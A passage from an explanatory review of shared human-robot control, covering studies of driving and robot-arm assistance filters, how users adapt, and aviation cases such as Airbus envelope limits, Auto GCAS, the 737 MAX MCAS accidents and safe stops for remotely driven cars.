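| Feeling in control | No significant difference | Significantly stronger |
| Smoothness, as rated by drivers | No significant difference | Significantly better |
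| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The human-centred filter was active 30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it changed the driver's command less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305, where each control runs from −1 to 1). Drivers seem to mind frequent small corrections less than rarer large ones. In the last-resort group, drivers felt less in control in the second session than in the first.

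The data don't support Oh and colleagues' strong conclusion that their filter doesn't compromise the driver's sense of agency. The unassisted drivers gave the highest ratings for control, and with groups of 29 and 25, a simple comparison would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. The filter's advantage over the last-resort filter is better supported, because the ratings agree with the measured changes to the commands.

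The drivers with the human-centred filter had almost no failures, but a worst-case guarantee requires none from any state the filter classes as safe. This filter has no such guarantee, because a neural network estimates its margins. The researchers also excluded hostile opponents, because a car that swerves into its neighbour on purpose makes overtaking impossible.

Drivers may also have come to rely on the filters. In the last session, the average lap time got worse in both groups that had lost their filter, while the unassisted group kept improving. These differences were not statistically significant.

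### A barrier applied after the blend

Guler and colleagues compared three ways to control a robot arm among obstacles. One ignored the obstacles, one added a penalty for going near them, and the third, BarrierIK, applied a barrier condition. They measured violation time and clearance in simulations without a person. The arm followed a preset path 40 times through a shelf-like frame and 40 times among moving cylinders.

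With BarrierIK, the arm spent much less time in violation than with the penalty method and penetrated obstacles less deeply. The average number of contacts fell from 19.3 to 16.8 at the shelf but rose from 1.6 to 2.1 among the cylinders. The arm also moved less smoothly, with 15% more joint jerk at the shelf and 62% more among the cylinders. The remaining violations arise because the program updates the arm in steps and uses a linear approximation of the barrier condition at each step, so the arm can touch an obstacle even when the barrier is exact in theory.

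Ten people then used virtual reality to pick up three cubes in a cluttered scene and put them in a basket. They tried each of the three methods with and without assistance, making five attempts at each combination. An attempt failed if it took over three minutes, if there were more than five collisions or if a cube fell out of reach. Success rates were around 80% for most combinations but lower for the penalty method with assistance. Assistance without a barrier tended to increase collisions. Using BarrierIK with assistance reduced them, but BarrierIK without assistance had the fewest.

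Participants were divided between those who preferred plain manual control and those who preferred assistance with BarrierIK. Assistance with BarrierIK had the best average rating, followed by manual control, but none of the differences between pairs of combinations was significant. The paper's abstract reports more trust and less interference, but its questionnaire covered workload, control, assistance and safety, so the ratings are at most indirect evidence about trust and interference.

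The assistance in this experiment gives the user a larger share of control when their command and the robot's diverge. The user can therefore pick up a different cube or none at all. In both cases, the barrier is meant to protect the arm and its surroundings, but it doesn't guarantee that the task gets done.

### People change how they steer

Many assistance systems are designed on the assumption that people steer the same way whether or not the robot is helping. Aronson and Short tested this assumption in two experiments, reported in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024).

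In the first, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into moving bubbles. The ball was fast enough to cross the window in under a second, so precise control was difficult. Each participant played for a minute with a human share of 1, a minute with 0.5 and a minute with 0. At a share of 0, the keys only influenced the robot's guess about which bubble the player wanted. The players popped more bubbles as their share fell, and afterwards described their strategies:

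| Strategy | Share of 1 | Share of 0.5 | Share of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed for clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Followed the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressed keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Pressed as little as possible | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The players' recorded key presses also changed direction most often with full control, less often with half and least often with none, and all three differences were significant. With half control, several players steered roughly towards a group of bubbles and left the fine movements to the robot.

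For the second experiment, the researchers put a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The robot's "assistance" pulled towards three false goals around the cups. Thirty people made four attempts each with a human share of 0.5. The researchers then made the task easier for those who had struggled and harder for those who had done well:

| Attempts | Participants | Human share | Robot speed | Success rate | Average time when successful |
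|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 30 | 0.5 | Normal | 35% (42 of 120) | 29.9 s |
| Last four, easier | 16 | 0.8 | Half | 95% (61 of 64) | 10.6 s |
| Last four, unchanged | 9 | 0.5 | Normal | 44% (16 of 36) | 14.9 s |
| Last four, harder | 5 | 0.2 | One and a half times | 50% (10 of 20) | 26.4 s |

Every participant succeeded at least once, and participants succeeded slightly more often with practice. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the human share, because the speed and the participants changed with it.

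This experiment reverses the roles of the worst-case game by pairing a willing human with an unhelpful robot. On the open floor, a robot with a share of 0.8 could keep the user away from a goal forever. These users still succeeded against a robot with that share in half of their attempts. The robot was wrong about the goal but wasn't trying to stop them. The cups lay inside the triangle of false goals, where the robot's pulls can balance, and the user's commands could shift that balance by changing the robot's estimate of the goal. Some participants looked for a position where the arm stayed still above a cup, then lowered the arm. A worst-case calculation for the user would not have predicted these successes, because it assumes a robot that chooses its actions to stop the user.

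More broadly, a person's recorded driving can be a poor guide to how they will steer once the controller changes. Suppose a wheelchair has a human share of 0.5 and its planner drifts to the right at 0.2 metres per second. A user who wants to go straight has to steer left at 0.2 metres per second. A model fitted to the same person's unassisted driving would predict no push to the left, while goal inference could mistake the push for a wish to turn left. If the designer then removes the drift, the user will stop pushing left, so data from the old controller will also be misleading.

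When a user learns a new strategy, this weakens any guarantee that relies on an estimate of how a person steers, such as the ones Jansen, Cubuktepe and their colleagues calculate. A worst-case proof still holds because it doesn't rely on such an estimate.

### Changing the share in a reaching task

*Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurements of how the human share affects speed. In the experiment, 24 people used a handheld controller to move a robot arm's gripper between targets on a ring as quickly as possible. The human share was 1, 0.6 or 0.2, and the robot always headed for the correct target, faster than a human expert could.

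Fitts' law predicts how long a person takes to reach a target from its difficulty, log₂(A/W + 1), where A is the distance to the target and W is its width. The researchers extended the law to include the robot's share. In terms of the human share α, their fitted formula is

time = −0.36 + 0.08α + (0.36 + 0.18α) × difficulty

| Human share | Easiest targets (12 cm away, 2 cm wide) | Hardest targets (24 cm away, 1 cm wide) |
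|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 s | 2.2 s |
| 0.6 | 1.0 s | 1.9 s |
| 0.2 | 0.8 s | 1.5 s |

The robot therefore saved the most time on the hardest targets. People also trusted the robot more and reported less workload when it had a larger share of control. The effect size, roughly the fraction of the variation that this share explains, was 0.55 for movement time, 0.14 for trust and 0.08 for workload. The experiment did not measure accuracy separately, because a reach ended only when the gripper was inside the target. The width of the target set how accurate the reach had to be.

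Part of the benefit comes from this robot blending positions instead of velocities. Once the robot's own command is at the centre of the target, the gripper's distance from the centre is α times that of the user's command. If α, the user's share, is 0.2, the target is in effect five times as wide. For a target 1 centimetre wide, the user's command can then be up to 2.5 centimetres from the centre instead of half a centimetre.

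The same arithmetic rules out a worst-case guarantee. If the user doesn't move, the robot covers 80% of the distance and stops. But a chair that blends velocities with the same human share of 0.2 would reach its goal even if the user pushed the other way. A designer therefore can't infer a guarantee from the share without knowing what the robot blends.

The participants also moved faster as the robot's share increased, apparently to keep up with it. Pan and colleagues note that this may depend on the robot being accurate. Their experiment can't show what users do when a robot with a share of 0.8 heads for the wrong target.

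### Guiding users while keeping their trust

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) described an earlier experiment that tested what happens when the robot has a different goal from the operator and may be right. They asked 51 people to clear two bottles off a table with a robot arm. Each participant chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then set the robot to prefer the other one. In practice, a robot might prefer one bottle because it is easier to grasp.

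The robot behaved in one of three ways. A fixed robot always went to its own choice of bottle and ignored the joystick. A compliant robot worked out which bottle the user wanted and went there. A third robot tried to persuade the user by starting towards its own choice, and estimated from the user's response how likely they were to switch. If the user kept pushing towards the other bottle, the robot went there instead. The program scored 11 points for the robot's bottle and 10 for the user's, and subtracted points for each moment of disagreement, so a long disagreement with a stubborn user would lose more points than the robot's bottle could gain.

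In the last of three trials, 9 of the 16 people with the persuading robot went to the robot's bottle. With the compliant robot, 15 of 17 people went to their own choice in all three trials. People trusted the persuading robot significantly more than the fixed one, rating it 3.94 out of 5 on average. The compliant robot was rated highest for trust, but not significantly higher than the persuading one.

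Of the three robots, only the fixed one satisfies a worst-case guarantee, since it reaches its chosen bottle whatever the user does with the joystick. It also had the lowest trust ratings, but it is an extreme case because it gave users no control. A filter that intervenes only when the goal is at risk might earn more trust, and the racing study suggests that how a filter intervenes matters.

The experiment defined the robot's choice as the better one, and the participants had no independent way to check it. If the robot had been wrong, the same method would have led these nine people to the worse bottle without reducing their trust. High trust is useful only when the robot deserves it, and this experiment doesn't test whether people can tell when it does.

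### Better results without a guarantee

In *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance*, Kalinowska, Fitzsimons and colleagues used a filter to train people. 28 volunteers pushed a robotic arm support to move a simulated cart, and tried to swing a pendulum on the cart upright and balance it. Everyone did three sets of 30 attempts. In the second set, 18 volunteers had a filter that blocked any push it predicted would not bring the pendulum closer to balance. The other ten practised without it.

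In the final set, when nobody had the filter, people who had trained with it balanced the pendulum for an average of 0.99 seconds per attempt, compared with 0.63 for the others. Their tracking error had also improved more, but their success rate was not significantly different. The researchers hoped that the filter would block skilled people less. It did, but the correlation between success before training and blocked pushes was only −0.14, so skill measured this way explains about 2% of the variation in blocked pushes.

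While it was active, the filter reduced errors but did not significantly raise the success rate, as one would expect from a filter that blocks bad pushes without adding good ones. When the controller replaced the blocked pushes with its own in simulation, a simulated operator who pushed at random succeeded in all 100 trials.

*Residual Copilot*, a much more recent system, improves people's work in small ways throughout the task. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, designed it for assembly tasks with gaps of less than a millimetre. It adds a learned correction to the operator's command:

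u = h + sc

where c is the correction and s is a fixed scale that limits its size. The operator decides where the arm goes, and the correction helps with alignment and contact.

Training a copilot takes far more practice than people can provide, so the researchers built a simulated operator from less than five minutes of recorded work. At each moment, this simulated operator finds similar recorded commands and replays a short sequence from one of them. Twelve novices then tried meshing gears and inserting pegs with the real robot, and four experienced operators tried threading a nut onto a bolt. Both groups alternated between working with and without the copilot.

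| Task | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Threading a nut (success rate) | 40% | 100% |
| Meshing gears (average time) | 16.4 s | 10.9 s |
| Inserting a peg (average time) | 26.0 s | 18.1 s |

The simulated operator is based on the assumption that people act much the same with and without assistance, but people in the bubble game acted differently when assisted. The researchers add random variations to the simulated operator's commands, and the copilot still helped real people. An imperfect model of the operator can evidently be good enough for useful assistance, though a proof that depended on it would fail.

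Sha and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee. Because the copilot's correction is limited in size, it cannot stop an operator from moving the arm away from the bolt. The same limit lets an operator who wants a different bolt go there. For people who know what they want and need help with precision, a limited correction seems better than guaranteed arrival.

### Why willing participants can't test the guarantee

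Suppose participants try two chairs on the open floor, 10 metres from the goal, one with a human share of 0.3 and the other with 0.6. Only the first is guaranteed to reach the goal within 25 seconds whatever the participant does. Anyone who pushes towards the goal gets there in 10 seconds in either chair, so even a thousand cooperative participants could not reveal the difference. It could be revealed by a single participant who pushed away from the goal for half a minute.

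Giving people no task removes some of this cooperation. In *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) let 20 people drive a simulated balancing robot and a simulated racing car however they liked. At each step, the filter predicted the results of more than 10,000 possible commands, discarded the unsafe ones and executed the one closest to the user's. It made both machines safer without any information about where the user wanted to go. But the researchers had asked the participants to avoid unsafe areas, so they were still cooperating with the filter.

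In a few tests, operators deliberately gave bad inputs. The operator in the electrical-switching test steered towards the wrong switch, and one participant in the wheelchair test by Jansen and colleagues made bad decisions. Both tests were small, and neither rewarded the operator for finding a weakness.

Tests with simulated bad operators are more common. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025), a system that chooses between a driver's plan and the car's own, was tested with a mock human designed to be imperfect. Sha and colleagues tested their copilot with simulated operators who were noisy or slow to respond. The pendulum filter was tested with random pushes. The mistakes in these tests were not chosen to be as harmful as possible.

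Oh and colleagues used something closer to a real opponent, but only while training their filter. Before 30% of the practice runs, a program drove the car into danger by repeatedly choosing the command with the lowest estimated safety margin. Before another 40%, it alternated between such commands and random ones. The same program could also test the trained filter, but it would share the network's errors because it relies on the same estimates.

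Human and simulated saboteurs would find different faults. For a simple machine, a computer can calculate the worst input at every moment and respond faster than any person. If the chair with a share of 0.3 took 27 seconds against this input, the designer would know the model was wrong, perhaps because the motors were slower than expected. But a simulated saboteur can only give inputs its programmer thought of. People might rock the chair, flick the joystick faster than the controller reads it, or learn to provoke an intervention and exploit it. A researcher could encourage this by paying them for every second of delay.

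Even then, as with simulations, seeing no failures would prove little. If 20 saboteurs made ten attempts each and never stopped the chair, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, assuming the attempts were independent and other users tried similar tactics.

Sabotage also tests only cases where the robot's goal is correct. The cup experiment tested a case where it is wrong, and so did *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving. In every automated trial, the car's automation failed without warning and steered towards a collision with a motorcycle. The researchers had told participants to intervene when the automation behaved unsafely. A car guaranteed to follow its planned path despite any steering input would have hit the motorcycle each time.

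## Experience with aircraft and remotely driven vehicles

For decades, airlines and air forces have flown aircraft that can overrule their pilots. Mistakes can kill people, and after a crash investigators reconstruct what the pilot and the automation each did. Regulators and manufacturers justify these designs with flight tests, simulation and engineering analysis, not as solutions to zero-sum games. But the designers still had to decide when the automation may overrule the pilot and whether the pilot can overrule it.

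### Limits that hold whatever the pilot does

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into electrical commands for the control surfaces. Since the A320 of 1988, Airbus has used these computers to keep its airliners inside the *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which an aircraft stays controllable and intact. Airbus (2023) lists limits on speed, pitch, bank and load in *normal law*, the standard control mode. Normal law also limits the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing stalls and loses much of its lift if this angle gets too large.

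The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the load limit in terms close to those of the adversarial model. According to its *Special Conditions* (2014) for the Airbus A350, the system prevents the pilot from exceeding the limit "inadvertently or intentionally".

The FAA also sets a minimum for the pilot's authority:

| Quantity | Most the A350 pilot can command in normal law | Least the system must allow |
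|---|---|---|
| Bank angle | 67° | 66° with flaps up, 60° with flaps down |
| Pitch | 30° up, 15° down | Whatever emergency manoeuvres need |
| Upward load | The structural limit | 2.5 g with flaps up, 2 g with flaps down |

The bank and load figures in the last column are consistent with each other. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the wings must carry 1/cos φ times the aircraft's weight, which is about 2.5 times at 66° and twice at 60°. The pilot can therefore make the tightest level turn that the required load allows.

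The FAA notes that some pilots had become used to being able to exceed the design load in an extreme emergency, such as avoiding a collision. An A350 pilot in normal law can't do that, even if bending the wing would be better than colliding. In return, the pilot can use the full range of the stick without judging how much is too much. Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) tells crews who suddenly need maximum performance to pull the stick fully back and rely on the protection.

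The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the A321neo XLR state that no manoeuvre by the pilot may cause a stall. To show this, test pilots pull the stick back to its stop and hold it there until the aircraft settles. They do this in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns, slowly at first and then faster. In icing conditions, the aircraft must pass while losing speed at up to 2 knots per second. Boeing asked the FAA to raise this to 3, but the FAA kept the figure it had used for an earlier A321neo.

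The tests include only some pilot inputs, although the requirement covers all of them. Holding the stick fully back is an obvious bad input to test, but it may not be the worst one. On the open floor with momentum, the most harmful human pushed one way and then the other.

### When normal law fails

According to Airbus, the protections survive any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. The aircraft then reverts to *alternate law* or *direct law*, in which the computers do less. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* explains that alternate law originally had no pitch protection and that neither law limits the bank angle.

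Pulling the stick fully back is therefore safe in normal law but can cause a fatal stall in the other laws. Airbus tells crews to start the stall recovery procedure immediately if they get a stall warning, because the warning may mean that the protection has been lost.

In June 2009, the crew of Air France Flight 447 faced such a change over the Atlantic. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight-control system rejected the unreliable data, disconnected the autopilot and reverted to a control law with fewer protections, as its designers had intended. This returned authority to the pilots when they were least prepared to use it. Startled, they pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

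Airbus has since added a pitch limit to alternate law. Newer systems also estimate airspeed to within 15 knots from the angle of attack, weight and load, so that the autopilot can stay on when the usual measurements fail.

Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners with these protections. This is encouraging, but the figure compares whole generations of aircraft. Newer ones also have different displays, engines and autopilots, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from limiting the pilot.

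### Limits a pilot can push through

Boeing's 777 discourages the pilot from going beyond a boundary but doesn't prevent it. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, calls this *envelope protection* and distinguishes it from *envelope limiting*, which does prevent it. Most of what Airbus calls protections are limits in this sense. If a 777 pilot tries to roll too far, a motor makes the control wheel much harder to turn, but the pilot can still continue the roll by pushing harder than the motor.

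The 777's design resembles the game that penalizes the human for effort. A bump or a moment of inattention probably won't overcome the heavy wheel, but a pilot who has a reason to exceed the boundary can. Force is an imperfect sign of good judgement, though, because a frightened pilot may also push hard. The 777 therefore offers no guarantee against a hostile pilot. The A350's limits can't be overridden, even by a pilot who is right to exceed them.

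### Taking over at the last moment

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) usually does not intervene. A fighter pilot may black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which an undamaged aircraft flew into the ground.

The system works in four steps:

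1. It combines the aircraft's position and motion with a digital map of the terrain.
2. It uses the aircraft's known performance to predict whether a collision is imminent.
3. If so, it waits until the last instant at which recovery is possible.
4. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

A simplified calculation shows how little time there is. If an aircraft dives at angle γ and speed v, and pulls up at n times the force of gravity without changing speed, it loses

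(v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

metres of height before levelling out, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 200 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull uses about 290 metres. If the aircraft is upside down and takes a second to roll upright first, it loses another 140 metres. The takeover therefore has to come about half as high again.

Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that supplies its combat aircraft, requires the system to prevent ground collisions and to activate only when necessary. Taking over early leaves more room for errors in the map or the prediction, but it would also interrupt manoeuvres that were going well, because fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one of the first saves, in which the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a fraction of a second before it would have hit the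 ground.

Auto GCAS closely resembles a least restrictive filter, but its boundary comes from one fixed recovery manoeuvre, not from a winning set computed over all possible manoeuvres. The boundary therefore doesn't account for other escapes, such as a turn that might save an aircraft in a narrow valley when it can no longer climb over the ridge ahead. Auto GCAS also enforces only safety, not liveness.

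The other important difference is that the pilot can override it, so a hostile pilot could still crash the aircraft. This is a reasonable tradeoff for an air force that trusts its conscious pilots, because the typical pilot who needs saving is unconscious or unaware of the danger and won't try to override it.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which developed it with the laboratory and NASA, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated, and Lockheed Martin's appears beside plans for June 2019, so the present total may well be higher. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes into the ground.

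The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported an Israeli contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit it to Israel's F-16s.

### When the automation is wrong about the aircraft

The automation in these systems rarely has the wrong goal, because everyone agrees that an aircraft should avoid stalling or hitting the ground. But it can have an incorrect estimate of what the aircraft is doing, which affects a pilot who is right in much the same way as a wrong goal would.

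In one incident, two of an Airbus A321's angle-of-attack sensors jammed during a climb. *Navigation* (2018), a directive from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains how such a fault can make the flight computers push the nose down. The angle at which the stall protection engages falls as the aircraft's Mach number, its speed relative to the speed of sound, rises. If two sensors stick at 5 degrees, for example, nothing happens while the protection engages at 8. Once the aircraft is fast enough for the engagement angle to fall below 5, the computers respond as if a stall were close and push the nose down. They continue to do so if the Mach number keeps rising.

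In the worst case, the pilot can't stop the nose-down movement even with the stick fully back. The limit holds whatever the pilot does, as intended, but now it is pushing an otherwise sound aircraft towards the ground. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* describes the nose-down movement in the incident as "per design". The crew regained control and landed safely. EASA ordered an emergency procedure and replacement sensors, and later let airlines drop the procedure on aircraft with suitable sensors and updated flight-control computers.

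Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a single bad sensor could trigger it, as happened in both accidents.

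Each activation of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds. If the pilots moved it back with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS could start again five seconds later. Because it could repeat without limit, MCAS had far more authority than a single activation suggests, and the stabiliser could eventually overpower the elevators, which the pilots moved with the control column. Pulling the column back normally interrupts automatic nose-down movement on a 737, but Boeing had disabled this for MCAS.

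The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, after which they could turn it with a hand wheel. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew faced the same fault, used these switches and reached their destination. The next day, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without using the switches, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. The electrical power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

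Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 report on the Lion Air accident, criticised the reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. It also found that the pilots' manuals and training omitted MCAS. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation in about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

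Investigators disagreed about the crew's part in the second accident. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS and its faulty input. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the Ethiopian report neglected the crew's handling of speed and trim. Both accounts can be true. An override that works only if startled people find the right procedure within seconds gives them much less authority than they appear to have on a diagram of the controls.

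Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 after several changes:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots are unable to keep control with the column alone.
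- Pilots have to train for it in a simulator.

The third change reverses the usual worst-case guarantee by limiting the automation so that the human can overcome its worst mistake. Under the first change, the aircraft loses the function when its two sensors disagree, because the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. With three sensors, a computer can discard the outlier, as the 777 does by using the middle of its three radio altimeter readings. Voting among sensors can still fail, as in the A321 incident, where two sensors froze at the same angle and outvoted the one that still worked.

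The computers can also go wrong. In October 2025, an A320 pitched down without any command from its pilots, and some passengers went to hospital. Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* reported that Airbus found intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. The flight-control system is meant to keep the aircraft within its structural limits, among others, but according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025), the fault could have moved the elevators enough to exceed them.

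### How far service records reach

Few researchers would have thought to simulate these combinations of frozen probes, solar radiation and confused crews. Accident reports are especially useful because they cover rare events under real danger, with operators who have every reason to do their best.

Years without an accident are much harder to interpret. Aviation regulators call a failure "extremely improbable" if its chance is around one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this from service records alone, at 95% confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to fly that long. Regulators therefore have to combine records with analysis of how each component can fail. That analysis relies on assumptions that can be wrong, such as the assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within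 four seconds.

Records also lack a comparison group, because no air force flies some of its jets without Auto GCAS to measure the system's effect. An unconscious F-16 pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died without it, but a distracted one might have looked up in time. A count of saves leaves out any unnecessary takeovers and any crashes that happened despite the system.

### Remote driving and the safe stop

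Remotely driven road vehicles have a much shorter record than aircraft. Their drivers can also lose the connection to the vehicle, a failure that pilots on board don't face. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) propose allowing remote driving only in conditions where the vehicle could bring itself to an acceptably safe stop without the connection.

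One example is an automated car that reaches a construction site it can't handle and calls a remote operator. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator can't steer, and the car's own driving system wasn't built for such a place. Companies often present remote operators as the answer to whatever the automation can't do. Under the proposed rule, remote operators could fill this role only where the car has a separate system that can at least stop safely among the cones and workers.

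The stopping system has to observe its surroundings and choose where and how to stop, because a car that simply brakes in a straight line may be hit from behind. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, stopping in 12 metres. A driver behind at the same speed who takes a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 30 metres, and so hits the car unless they were at least 18 metres back. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers also found a high probability of rear-end collisions.

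In one of the paper's examples, a car's automation can handle a motorway in dry weather, and its remote-driving system can also handle rain, including a safe stop. Neither can handle snow, so the authorities might permit the car to use that motorway in summer but not in winter. A German regulation of July 2025 requires remotely driven vehicles to have a function for stopping with minimal risk, but doesn't specify in detail how it should work.

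The rule has the same logic as a filter with a backup controller. It would remove the need to prove that a mobile network never fails, which no vehicle maker could do. But it covers only the loss of the connection, so an operator who is still connected can steer into a wall. It also guarantees only that the vehicle stops, not that it reaches its destination. The vehicle must also detect when it is leaving the permitted conditions, and Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail to do so.

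The paper argues for a design but reports no vehicle tests of it. One of its authors works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars. The researchers accept that a vehicle able to stop itself safely in all permitted conditions would already count as highly automated, so makers of remotely driven vehicles would still have to do the hardest part of the work.

Stopping can also be the wrong goal, for example when a fire is approaching the road. Brettin and colleagues suggest that emergencies and natural disasters might justify driving outside the permitted conditions, but leave this for further study. The operator could then keep driving to get a passenger away from the fire, but if the connection failed, nothing would guarantee that the car could stop safely.
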